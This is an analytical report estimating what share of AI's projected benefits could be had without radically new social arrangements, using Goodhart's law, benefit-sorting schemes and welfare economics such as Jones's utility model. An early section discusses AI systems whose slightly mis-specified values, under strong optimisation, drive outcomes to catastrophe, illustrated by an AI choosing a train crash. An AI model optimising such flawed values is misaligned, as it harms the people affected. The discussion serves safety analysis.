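# Estimating how much of AI's projected value is reachable within familiar conditions

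## The question and the ideas it rests on

Forecasters expect artificial intelligence to bring large gains in income, health and science, and they often add these gains into one sum. But the gains differ in how much society has to change before anyone enjoys them. If AI helps researchers cure a common cancer, patients who would have died can return to their jobs and families in a society they already know, and almost everyone would call that good. If AI replaces all human work, output might rise much more than any cure could raise it, but people would need a new source of income and probably a new basis for status and political bargaining power. No society has lived that way, and thoughtful people disagree about whether such a life would be fulfilling.

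This report asks how much of AI's projected value, like a cure for cancer, could be reached within familiar conditions, and how much would require a radically new social arrangement. *Familiar conditions* are states of the world similar enough to those people have lived in that their judgements of good and bad are largely settled. A *radically new social arrangement* is a way of organising work, family, law or population that no society has yet lived under, such as an economy with no market for human labour. The question matters because one response to the dangers of AI is to keep its effects within familiar conditions, and judging that response requires some idea of how much of AI's value it would give up.

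### Goodhart's law and unsettled goals

The case for staying within familiar conditions begins with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal when people push hard to improve the measure. If managers judge a hospital by its waiting times, staff can improve the figure by leaving patients in ambulances outside, where the clock has not started. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". It also describes extremal Goodhart, the most worrying version for powerful AI, in which a measure matches a goal across the situations people have seen, but strong optimisation moves the world outside that range. Weak optimisation may reveal no fault in the measure, so the failure can arrive with little warning.

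*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how small an error in an AI's values can lead to catastrophe in a simplified world with a finite number of possible states. Humans give each state a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the AI's values differ from the human ones on no more than a set fraction of the states. After training, the AI optimises, moving more probability onto the states it values most as its power grows. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values catastrophic if this process drives human value down to the lowest level available, whatever the starting point and method of optimising. They prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, the AI's values can be catastrophic once the training guarantee allows an error about even one state.

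Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible states. Humans value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An AI that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1.0 is right about three of the four states, yet it chooses the crash because it values that state most. The requirement loosens if humans consider some states perfect, since the AI then has to be wrong about more states before it must do harm.

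This result shows that such an AI could slip through, but it gives no probability that training would produce one. It also concerns optimising power that grows without limit. Not every imperfect measure leads to disaster. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy and classifies what happens to the goal as the measure rises. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. In the benign case, the measure stops being correlated with the goal, yet the goal keeps improving. In practice, it is difficult to tell these cases apart beforehand. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance because they lack a mathematical description of the gap between what they intended and what the trained system does.

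All of this assumes that there is a true goal, which the measure can differ from. In the junction example, everyone agrees that a crash is bad, so an inspector who looked at the fourth state would catch the mistake. But if people have no settled view of a state, an inspector has nothing to check the AI's values against.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a reason to expect this in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing. On hedonism, wellbeing depends on good and bad experiences. On preference-satisfactionism, it depends on people getting what they want. The objective list view adds goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today the three have fairly similar practical implications, because money, education and health help people on any of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that this agreement is an accident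 of present circumstances. A very advanced civilisation could design beings that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. A hedonist might think a galaxy of them close to ideal, while an objective list theorist might think almost everything of value had been lost.

Scott Alexander had made the same point with everyday examples in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Alexander thinks happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning. A child learns the word "happiness" from easy cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in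 chronic pain, and can't tell from them which of the three the word refers to. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split toward opposite corners of the map. The systems agree about familiar cases but can disagree sharply about unfamiliar ones.

Moral views may start to diverge in more familiar conditions than Alexander supposes. Alexey Guzey argues in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* that positive emotion and meaning already conflict in ordinary lives, since the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. That seems too strong as a general rule (a patient whose chronic pain stops may well gain on both counts), but the survey rankings do show some divergence among existing countries. Moorhouse and MacAskill also list moral outlooks, from religious conservatism to environmentalism,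 on which the present world is a continuing catastrophe. So "largely settled" can only mean that people agree less disease and less poverty would be improvements, and that they have long experience of living with the disagreements that remain.

### The proposal and its price

The proposal that follows is to build *outcome-conservative AI*, which may be highly capable but brings about only outcomes within familiar conditions. Charlie Steiner comes close to this proposal in *Goodhart: Endgame*, an essay on how AI might learn human values. Steiner looks for designs that are conservative about pushing the world away from situations where people's preferences make sense. Steiner thinks the idea of a preference breaks down beyond the point where different models of human preferences begin to conflict, whereas some readers might suspect that a paradise lies there.

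A commenter on the essay objects that the future always differs from the past, especially if AI invents new technologies, so sometimes every available option is unfamiliar. To meet this objection, the proposal has to draw its boundary according to how people would live afterwards, not how new the technology is. A cancer drug may contain a molecule that has never existed and still leave its patients with lives that anyone can evaluate. A drug that ended ageing might be no more novel as chemistry, but it would unsettle inheritance, careers and family size. Even a well-drawn boundary would leave familiar dangers such as war and tyranny inside it. Steiner accepts that avoiding unfamiliar states does nothing about bad things in familiar ones, which call for other safeguards.

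The more serious objection is that the proposal may forgo most of the benefit. Steiner concedes a "heavy cost" for anyone who hopes to remake the galaxy. MacAskill suggests that when people picture utopia, they describe a society like their own without its worst flaws and with plenty of what they already want. The improvement from today's world to that common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the improvement from there to the best futures humanity could achieve. If so, a rule that keeps AI within familiar conditions would still allow the common-sense utopia but give up the much larger gains beyond it.

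Both sides therefore need to know how much value would be lost under the limit. Supporters of the limit have a much easier case if familiar conditions hold most of the value, because the limit then protects against danger at little loss. If familiar conditions hold only a hundredth of the value, supporters have to show that the danger outside is close to overwhelming. Opponents argue that too much would be lost, and that argument fails if the loss turns out to be small.

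### Limits on outcomes and limits on systems

Most proposals to restrain AI instead limit how capable or autonomous the systems are. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which choose from the best-scoring fraction of possible actions rather than always taking the very best. Maier and colleagues want a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes banning superintelligence and any AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability, while encouraging controllable "Tool AI".

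A limit on outcomes and a limit on systems can rule out different things. A very capable AI could work only on drug discovery and leave the labour market largely unchanged, while modest tools could eliminate whole occupations if every firm adopted them. Keep The Future Human predicts huge displacement of labour over a period of years even if the most powerful systems are forbidden, and it recommends some form of universal basic income or assets in response. So a limit on systems doesn't guarantee familiar conditions. It may also rule out benefits compatible with those conditions, if some cures need more capable AI than the limit allows.

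For this reason, an estimate of the value lost to one kind of limit cannot stand in for an estimate of the other. Keep The Future Human says that under its own proposal "we may lose surprisingly little", but acknowledges that cures for disease would take longer. It gives no figures for either claim. It also says that humanity can wait, which applies to limits on outcomes too. A society that kept to familiar conditions for thirty years and then moved on would lose thirty years of the larger benefits, but might keep all the benefits after that. No later generation could make up the loss to people who died during the wait.

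### The reachable share and the opportunity cost

Call the gains available within familiar conditions the *familiar package*, and the full set available without that limit the *radical package*. The radical package includes everything in the familiar one. Let B be the value of a world without the AI gains, F the value of the same world with the familiar package, and R its value with the radical package. Then:

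Reachable share = (F − B) / (R − B)

Opportunity cost = R − F

If, for illustration, B is 100, F is 140 and R is 180, the familiar package gains 40 and the radical package gains 80. The reachable share is 50 per cent and the opportunity cost is 40. Dividing 140 by 180 would give 78 per cent, which is wrong because it credits AI with value that the world had anyway. The share and the opportunity cost also measure different things. If F were 104 and R were 108, the share would still be 50 per cent, but the opportunity cost would be only 4.

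The reachable share determines how much risk would justify staying within familiar conditions. Suppose, again for illustration, that the familiar package is certain, and that an attempt at the radical package fails with probability p and leaves the world at B. Staying within familiar conditions then has the higher expected value whenever p exceeds one minus the reachable share. If the share is 90 per cent, a risk of failure above 10 per cent justifies the limit, but if the share is 1 per cent, the risk must exceed 99 per cent. With the invented numbers, the risk must exceed 50 per cent if failure returns the world to B, but only about 22 per cent if failure destroys everything and takes the value of the world to zero.

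### GDP, productivity, discounting and the baseline

Studies of AI's benefits rely on four economic ideas, and each can move the reachable share.

*Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services produced within a country. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis gives this definition for the United States in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. GDP equals the value of everything produced minus the value of what was used up in production. It is a poor guide to health, because a cure that gives a retired woman ten more good years may barely change it.

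*Productivity* is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. If an office does the same work in half the hours, its labour productivity has doubled. How much GDP rises as a result depends on what the staff do with the hours saved.

*Discounting* converts future benefits into present values by dividing a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), guidance for the British government, used a rate of 3.5 per cent, so £100 in thirty years counted as about £36 today. Impatience and the risk of catastrophe accounted for 1.5 points of the rate. The other 2 points reflected growth, because people will be richer later and an extra pound will mean less to them. The Treasury left out the growth part for health, reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, so £100 of health benefit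 in thirty years counted as about £64. The choice of rate could change how a package heavy in cures compares with one heavy in income.

The British government has since lowered its headline rate to 3 per cent (University of York, 2026). Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, had recommended that figure to the Treasury, along with an end to the separate health rate. They would let the money value of health rise over time instead, which can have much the same effect. Their advice on very large, "transformational" projects matters more here. They warn against relying too heavily on a standard schedule of rates for these projects, and ask for an explicit analysis of welfare. The Treasury's February formula for the discount rate assumed that consumption per person would grow by 2 per cent a year. With 10 per cent growth, the same formula gives a rate of 11.5 per cent.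 Anyone who applies a standard rate to an AI boom is therefore discounting the gains from extraordinary growth at a rate that assumes ordinary growth.

The *counterfactual baseline*, B in the formulas, is the world as it would develop without the AI gains. Gains are measured against this baseline rather than against today's world because incomes and medicine would improve anyway. If deaths from some cancer would fall by a third over thirty years without AI and by two thirds with it, only the second third counts as a gain from AI. Anyone using the baseline must also specify which AI it leaves out, because people already use a good deal of AI.

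A literature search found no published study that fully divides AI's projected value between familiar and radical gains. Economists have estimated what AI might add to growth, and health economists have estimated what longer lives are worth, but for other purposes and often with different baselines. Anyone who wants a figure for the reachable share has to combine these separate estimates.

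## Sort the benefits by what they require of society

To calculate the reachable share, someone has to decide which gains belong in the familiar package. Few forecasts of AI's benefits come with a label saying how familiar they are, so it helps to ask what society would have to change before people could enjoy each one. The answers fall into four classes:

- *Fits as is.* Existing institutions can deliver the gain. A hospital that buys better software for reading scans keeps the same staff, rules and patients.
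- *Needs reform.* Firms have to reorganise or governments have to revise rules, as both have often done before.
- *Known in miniature.* The gain needs an arrangement that small groups have lived under but no whole society has, such as income transfers large enough for everyone to live on.
- *Without precedent.* The gain needs an arrangement that nobody has lived under at any scale.

There are two reasonable places to draw the boundary of familiar conditions. The *narrow line* includes gains that fit as is and gains that need reform. The *broad line* also includes gains known in miniature. The narrow line follows the definition of a radically new social arrangement more strictly, because a small group is not a society. The broad line suits someone who thinks the experience of small groups is enough to judge by.

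The choice between the narrow and broad lines can greatly change the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI's gains are worth 100 in total, of which 10 fit society as it is, 20 need reform, 30 need arrangements known only in miniature and 40 need arrangements without precedent. The narrow line includes the first two groups, so the reachable share is 30 per cent. The broad line adds the third, which raises the share to 60 per cent. If failure returns the world to the baseline, the limit is justified when the risk of failure is above 70 per cent on the narrow line or 40 per cent on the broad one.

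*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) offers the closest existing classification, which has three levels. AI at the lowest level could irreversibly change one sector, such as education. AI at the middle level could change most important aspects of life. AI at the top level is so extreme that people might need new measures of human progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) compares the middle level to electricity and the top level to the steam engine and farming. But these levels describe how much a technology might change society, not what a particular benefit requires of society.

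### Outcome, route and consequences

A benefit can be familiar in one respect and strange in another, so we need to ask separately whether the outcome, the route to it, and its consequences are familiar.

A cure for a common cancer would be a familiar kind of benefit, but the research behind it may be done very differently from today's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will speed up biology most by doing nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing new methods. If all research were done this way, it would not need human scientists, and the same AI could probably do most other office work too.

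When the outcome is familiar and the route isn't, the next step is to look for a different route. Laboratories led by human scientists with AI tools might find the same cure later. If they would, the cure stays in the familiar package and the estimate has to include the cost of the delay. That delay could be long, since Amodei thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could make the major discoveries in biology come ten times faster or more. On the other hand, Amodei also lists limits that intelligence can't quickly remove. Cells grow at their own speed, and human trials often take years. These limits slow both routes. If automated researchers found a drug in two years and human teams took ten, and trials took eight years either way, patients would wait ten years or eighteen. The discovery would be five times faster, but the wait would be less than twice as long on the slower route.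 (These numbers are invented too.)

A benefit's consequences count only if they remain after society has responded with tools it already has. A cure for one cancer would lengthen some retirements, and governments could respond by raising contributions or the pension age. But twenty cures might each be easy for a pension system to absorb and together lengthen retirement so much that the system no longer works. So it's worth sorting the benefits one at a time, then checking whether those that individually fit familiar conditions still do so together.

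The sorter chooses the least demanding route to a benefit that would work, then classes the benefit by the most demanding of its three answers.

### Improving one task or rebuilding the system

It can be hard to tell whether a gain is possible in society as it is or requires reform. Gaskell's *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change* summarises a helpful distinction from *Power and Prediction*, a book by three economists at the University of Toronto. A *point solution* improves an existing procedure without changing anything around it. An *application solution* adds a new procedure, also without changing the rest. A *system solution* works only if people change other procedures that depend on the one being improved.

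The best example in *AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built...if we let it*, by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans, is a hypothetical AI that predicts what each pupil should learn next. In an ordinary school it would help a little, but a child who finished the year's curriculum early couldn't move on, because the teacher was trained to teach that grade. The same AI would be worth much more in a school where tutors came and went according to what each pupil needed.

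The same three economists give a formal version in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021). A retailer makes two decisions, what to recommend to a customer and what to stock. A right recommendation is worth α, stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ, and getting both right together is worth β, which is larger than α + γ. The retailer's return is:

R = m × (α if the recommendation is right + γ if the stock matches it) + (1 − m) × (β if both are true)

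Here m is the firm's *modularity*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much value each decision produces without the other. Amazon is fairly modular, because a customer may buy a second-best item that is in stock. A service that posts clothes to people's homes is much less modular, because customers return whatever they dislike.

Without AI, the retailer recommends its most popular item to everyone, and the stock manager always has it ready. Say this item is right for 60 per cent of customers, and let α be 4, γ be 2 and β be 10. AI then identifies the right item for every customer. The following returns come from putting these invented numbers into the model:

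| Type of firm | No AI | AI, but the stock manager doesn't know what it recommends | AI, and the stock manager knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully modular (m = 1) | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Fully interdependent (m = 0) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

AI alone adds nothing to the interdependent firm. The share of recommendations that are right rises from 60 to 100 per cent, but the share that the stock matches falls from 100 to 60 per cent. Once the two managers talk to each other, the interdependent firm gains more than the modular one.

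This seems to be happening in software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed about 700 firms and found that AI agents raised the lines of code written by 30 per cent. Finished work showed no significant increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Reviewing the extra code had become the bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar pattern from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. These figures show how much of a gain can be held up inside a firm, but not how much the firm would recover by rebuilding its review process.

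*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes how the effort of using AI grows. One person using it for self-contained tasks mostly needs training and a way to check the results. Involving other roles takes more coordination, and eventually the organisation has to redesign its workflow. This gives a first practical test for sorting benefits. A gain fits existing conditions if workers can adopt the AI without their colleagues having to change, and it needs reform if they can't.

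The narrow line has to include reform, because firms reorganise all the time without anyone thinking they have entered a new form of society. If familiar conditions covered only benefits that fit existing arrangements unchanged, the familiar package might contain little more than point solutions, and it would look much smaller than it should.

"System" can refer to changes of very different sizes, though. A school with roaming tutors is a rebuilt system, but parents could soon tell whether their children were learning and happy. A system solution goes beyond the narrow line only when people have to rebuild something as large as the labour market or the family, and no society has lived with the new version.

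*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the whole product. In this model, firms may have to automate several tasks at once even when AI improves gradually. A planner who wants only the part of a gain that requires little social change may therefore find that no firm would choose to stop there. But the paper also finds that partial automation can raise workers' income by making the tasks left to humans more valuable, which is one way incomes could grow a great deal with jobs intact.

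### Six cases

Utah's experiment with AI prescribing is a good example of reform because the rule and its revision are both on the public record. In October 2026, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* for Becker's Hospital Review, the state allowed Nolla Health to have AI write first prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the AI examines pictures of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The state's general account of such pilots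 gives a slightly different timetable, but review still starts with every case and later shifts to samples.

Utah's trial of AI for routine medication refills required reform because state rules stood in the way. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to one company for a limited time, here twelve months, but only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule itself. The trial requires nothing beyond reform, since a licensed physician remains the prescriber of record and patients can still sue for malpractice. The office's director told Fierce Healthcare, in *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, that its parent department sets and changes who does what "all the time".

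Reform can still be contentious. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes how the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended in April 2026 that Utah suspend an earlier pilot, in which a different company's AI renews prescriptions. A law professor told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot also raises unanswered questions under federal law, which a state can't waive. The outcome is still familiar, because the dispute is about whether the method is safe and lawful, not whether treating acne is good for the patient.

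The table sorts this case with five others.

| Benefit | Outcome | Route | Consequences | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI prescribing pilot | Familiar: patients get standard acne treatments | Familiar after a change in the rules: physicians stay responsible | Familiar: less waiting, and more time for dermatologists to see serious cases | Needs reform |
| Cure for one cancer | Familiar: patients survive and go home | Familiar if human-led laboratories could find it, perhaps later | Familiar: some retirements last longer | Fits as is |
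| Doubled income with jobs intact | Familiar: many people have seen incomes double in their lifetimes | Familiar after firms reorganise | Familiar: people buy more and still earn their living | Needs reform |
| The same income without jobs | Familiar only to small groups who live without wages | Unfamiliar at scale: transfers have to replace most wages | Uncertain: work no longer gives people status or bargaining power | Known in miniature, but disputable |
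| Life expectancy of 150 | Unfamiliar: nobody has lived that long | Possibly familiar: medical research | Unfamiliar: careers of a century, and five or more generations alive at once | Without precedent, apart from the earlier extra years |
| Digital persons with rights | Unfamiliar: conscious minds that run on computers | Unfamiliar: law has to decide which programs are persons | Unfamiliar: a person who can make copies could multiply their votes | Without precedent |

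Doubled income appears twice because two very different societies can have the same GDP. Incomes growing at 2 per cent a year double in about 35 years, so many people in rich countries have lived through a doubling with jobs intact. AI might bring such a doubling sooner. If it took five years instead of 35, it would strain firms and workers more, but people would still live in a recognisable way afterwards.

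The case is much harder without jobs. In an essay on the possible benefits of AI, Rudolf and Florence offer some small precedents for life after scarcity, including the Victorian upper class and Burning Man, a week-long festival in the desert. They admit that people whose needs are met can fall into exhausting contests for status. I'd add retired people to the list, since many of them live well without wages.

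But other people's work supported all of these groups. Servants kept the Victorian households running, and pensions depend on workers or on savings from past work. A sceptic could reasonably say that a whole country without jobs has no precedent, and move the case outside the broad line.

Sorting depends on how people live, and a life expectancy of 150 would be a radical change because it would create stages of life that nobody has experienced. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei's argument that another doubling would be "on trend", since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. But much of that rise came from fewer deaths among children and young adults, which let more people reach an old age that already existed.

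### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat "accompanied by" as if it meant "requires". Someone who reads a forecast in which AI cures cancer and also replaces most workers may put the cure outside familiar conditions just because the forecast includes both. One test is whether patients could still get the cure if a law protected every job outside the laboratory. If they could, the cure doesn't require the loss of those jobs. The opposite mistake is to assume that every benefit can be separated from the disruptive changes forecast alongside it. If Amodei is right about where the speed comes from, a ban on automated researchers would delay many cures, so getting them that quickly doesn't count as reachable within familiar conditions.

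The same name can also cover benefits that require different things of society. "Basic income" could mean a small monthly payment on top of wages, which needs only reform, or a payment that replaces wages for everyone. "AI doctor" could mean Utah's acne service or a health system with no human physicians. Anyone sorting benefits should write down who receives each one, how large it is and what a recipient's week would look like, and then sort that description.

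Many benefits are mixtures, and it is better to split them and value the parts separately, because forcing a mixture into one class can badly distort the estimate. For example, a life expectancy of 150 includes the years between 80 and 100, which many people have already lived and which would require reform at most. Leaving the whole benefit out of the familiar package omits those years, while including all of it adds fifty years of life that no one knows how to organise. The school AI can be split in the same way, into what it adds to existing classrooms and what more it adds once the school has changed.

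### Have several people sort independently

Even careful sorters will disagree, because they have to judge what counts as a precedent. So several people should independently sort the same written descriptions and give a reason for each choice. They should do this before they see what the benefits are worth, so that nobody is tempted to classify a large benefit to suit a preferred answer. It helps if the sorters have different backgrounds. An economist and a trade unionist may have quite different ideas about how familiar a life without work would be.

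Raw agreement flatters the result, since people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 14 of 20 benefits, their observed agreement is 70 per cent. If each person uses the four classes equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 25 per cent, so kappa is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

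Where people disagree matters more than the overall score. Two people who differ over whether a cancer cure fits as is or needs reform will calculate the same reachable share, because both classes lie inside the narrow line. If they differ over whether income without jobs is known in miniature or without precedent, the share on the broad line could change enormously. If their written reasons show that they pictured different things, someone should rewrite the description and have them sort the benefit again. If they pictured the same thing and still disagree, the estimate should give the reachable share under each classification.

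## Choose a measure of value

The measure used to value the sorted benefits can change the reachable share more than any disagreement about sorting. Suppose the familiar package doubles everyone's income and the radical package multiplies it by 55. The first adds one present income per person and the second adds 54, so if value means income, the reachable share is just under 2 per cent. But extra money usually does less for people the more they already have, and a measure that allows for this can put the share above 50 per cent for the same two packages.

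### GDP and consumer surplus

GDP is convenient because economists' forecasts of AI's effects usually use it. But it omits unpaid work such as caring for children, and it can rise after an accident because people spend money on repairs, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* points out. It also counts an extra $1,000 of income the same whether it goes to a cleaner or a billionaire.

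GDP can even be higher in the worse of two worlds. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) describes an economy that produces only food, with productivity rising by 5 per cent a year, until someone invents string quartets, whose productivity rises by only 1 per cent a year. Once people have plenty of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent. Eventually GDP is lower than it would have been without string quartets, although people are better off with them. Something similar could happen if AI made software almost free and people spent the savings on human teachers and nurses.

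*Consumer surplus* is the benefit people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 for a book and buys it for $10 has a surplus of $20, while GDP includes only the $10. The gap between what people would pay and what they do pay is especially wide for AI chatbots, since most users pay little or nothing.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the surplus by asking American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to draw a demand curve, and calculated the average valuation from the area under it. In March 2026 this was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users, up from $116 billion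 in July 2025. By comparison, consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025. A further survey in July 2026 put the American surplus at $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, and the growth came from new users.

Individual valuations varied widely around the average. Half of users said they would give up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12 per cent refused even $500. The calculation caps every valuation at $500, so the true total may be higher. But the offers were hypothetical, and people's answers can differ from what they would do.

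The larger problem for estimating the reachable share is that this method needs people who already have what is being valued. A chatbot user can judge what a month without the chatbot would be like, but nobody can judge in the same way what they would accept to give up a life expectancy of 150. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out company profits and any change in the rate of scientific discovery, which could be a large part of what AI is worth. Their figure is still useful for the familiar package, because people enjoy these gains under present institutions, but only if the baseline leaves out today's chatbots. Otherwise the surplus from those chatbots is already in B.

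### Jones's utility function

Comparing the value of cures with that of higher incomes requires a common unit, and neither GDP nor consumer surplus measures both well. Economists therefore use welfare measures that combine what people consume with how long they live. Jones and Klenow built one that also covers leisure and inequality. The World Economic Forum (2016) reports that, by their measure, living standards grew by about 3 per cent a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2 per cent. At those rates, welfare doubles in about 24 years and income in about 36.

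The most useful version for AI comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for AI's benefits. To answer, Jones needs a function that turns a person's yearly consumption, c, into a yearly amount of wellbeing, or *utility*:

u(c) = ubar + c^(1 − gamma) / (1 − gamma)

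When gamma is 1, the function becomes u(c) = ubar + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Consumption, c, is measured in units of the present American average, about $40,000.

*Gamma*, the curvature, sets how fast extra income loses value as people grow richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if gamma is 2, and an eighth as much if gamma is 3.

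The constant *ubar* is there because Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When gamma is above 1, the other term is negative, so without a positive constant even a comfortable life would count as worse than death. To find the right constant, Jones looks at how people trade money against small risks of dying. Their choices suggest a value of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which is $250,000 for each year. (A later section looks at how researchers arrive at such figures.) That is about six times average consumption. In the model, the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption is:

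v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. At today's average, c and u′(c) both equal 1, so the value of a year is u(1), and Jones needs u(1) to equal 6. That makes ubar 6 when gamma is 1, 7 when gamma is 2 and 6.5 when gamma is 3.

For any gamma above 1, utility has a ceiling of ubar, because c^(1 − gamma) shrinks towards zero as consumption rises. At gamma 2, the function is 7 − 1/c. An average American today is at 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would improve a year of life by only a sixth. Doubling that person's income would raise their utility to 6.5, halfway to the ceiling.

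With the same numbers, one more year of life at today's income adds 6 units, and doubling income adds half a unit a year. So at gamma 2, a person would need twelve years of doubled income to gain as much as from one more year of life.

It also matters who gets the income. If everyone has this function with gamma 2, a person who consumes half the average is at 5, and doubling their income takes them to 6. That one-unit gain is as large as the gain an average person would get from infinite consumption. A familiar package that mostly raised low incomes could therefore be worth far more than the average rise in income suggests.

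### How much of a large rise a small one captures

The function makes it possible to compare a modest rise in income with a huge one. If consumption rises k-fold from c, utility increases by:

u(kc) − u(c) = c^(1 − gamma) × (k^(1 − gamma) − 1) / (1 − gamma)

The constant ubar has dropped out, because it is the same before and after. For a larger, K-fold rise, the expression is the same with K in place of k. Dividing the first by the second also removes the starting level c and leaves:

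Share captured = (1 − k^(1 − gamma)) / (1 − K^(1 − gamma))

When gamma is 1, the share is ln k / ln K. If gamma were 0, an extra dollar would be worth the same to everyone, and the share would be (k − 1) / (K − 1), the income comparison that opened this section.

The 55-fold rise in that comparison comes from Jones. In the simplest version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more, so the risk becomes less worth taking. Society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk, which is 10. At gamma 1, that value rises from today's 6 to 10 only after ln c has risen by 4, a roughly 55-fold rise in consumption. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction over the period. At gamma 2, society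 should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the ratio would be 5, which is below today's 6, so society should never start.

Jones made up the risk figures to show how the model works, so the 55-fold rise is not a forecast. American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. But forty years of 10 per cent growth, which produces the 55-fold rise, is a reasonable stand-in for a radical package. The table below applies Jones's function to that rise and to doubled income with jobs intact, one of the familiar gains in the previous section. The shares in the last column were calculated for this report.

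| Gamma | Utility today | Income doubled | Income up 55-fold | Ceiling | Share captured by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.69 | 10.01 | None | 17% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 6.59 | 7.73 | 8 | 34% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.50 | 6.98 | 7 | 51% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.38 | 6.50 | 6.5 | 75% |

At gamma 2 or more, it hardly matters how rich the radical future would be. At gamma 2, doubling captures 56 per cent of the value of a tenfold rise and 50 per cent of the value of an infinite one. This helps because forecasts of the most extreme growth are the least reliable. At gamma 1, the size of the larger rise matters a great deal, since doubling captures 30 per cent of the value of a tenfold rise but only 10 per cent of the value of a thousandfold one.

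The formula needs both rises measured from the baseline in the same future year, and it is easy to measure them from today by mistake. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would more than double incomes in 40 years, so a 55-fold rise from today is about a 25-fold rise over the baseline. If the familiar package is worth twice the baseline, the share becomes 22 per cent at gamma 1 and 52 per cent at gamma 2.

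### Lifetime welfare and longer lives

So far the calculation covers one year of one person's life. To include growth over time and changes in death rates, Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year and discounts it. For gamma above 1, the total is:

U(g, m) = N × ubar / (ρ − b + m) + N × c^(1 − gamma) / [(1 − gamma) × (ρ − b + m + (gamma − 1) × g)]

N is the initial population and c is initial consumption per person. The yearly rates are g for consumption growth, m for deaths, b for births and ρ (rho) for discounting. The first term is what total welfare would be if everyone were at the ceiling from the beginning. The second term is negative and represents what people lose by being below the ceiling. Faster growth shrinks this loss without changing the first term, while a lower death rate makes the first term larger.

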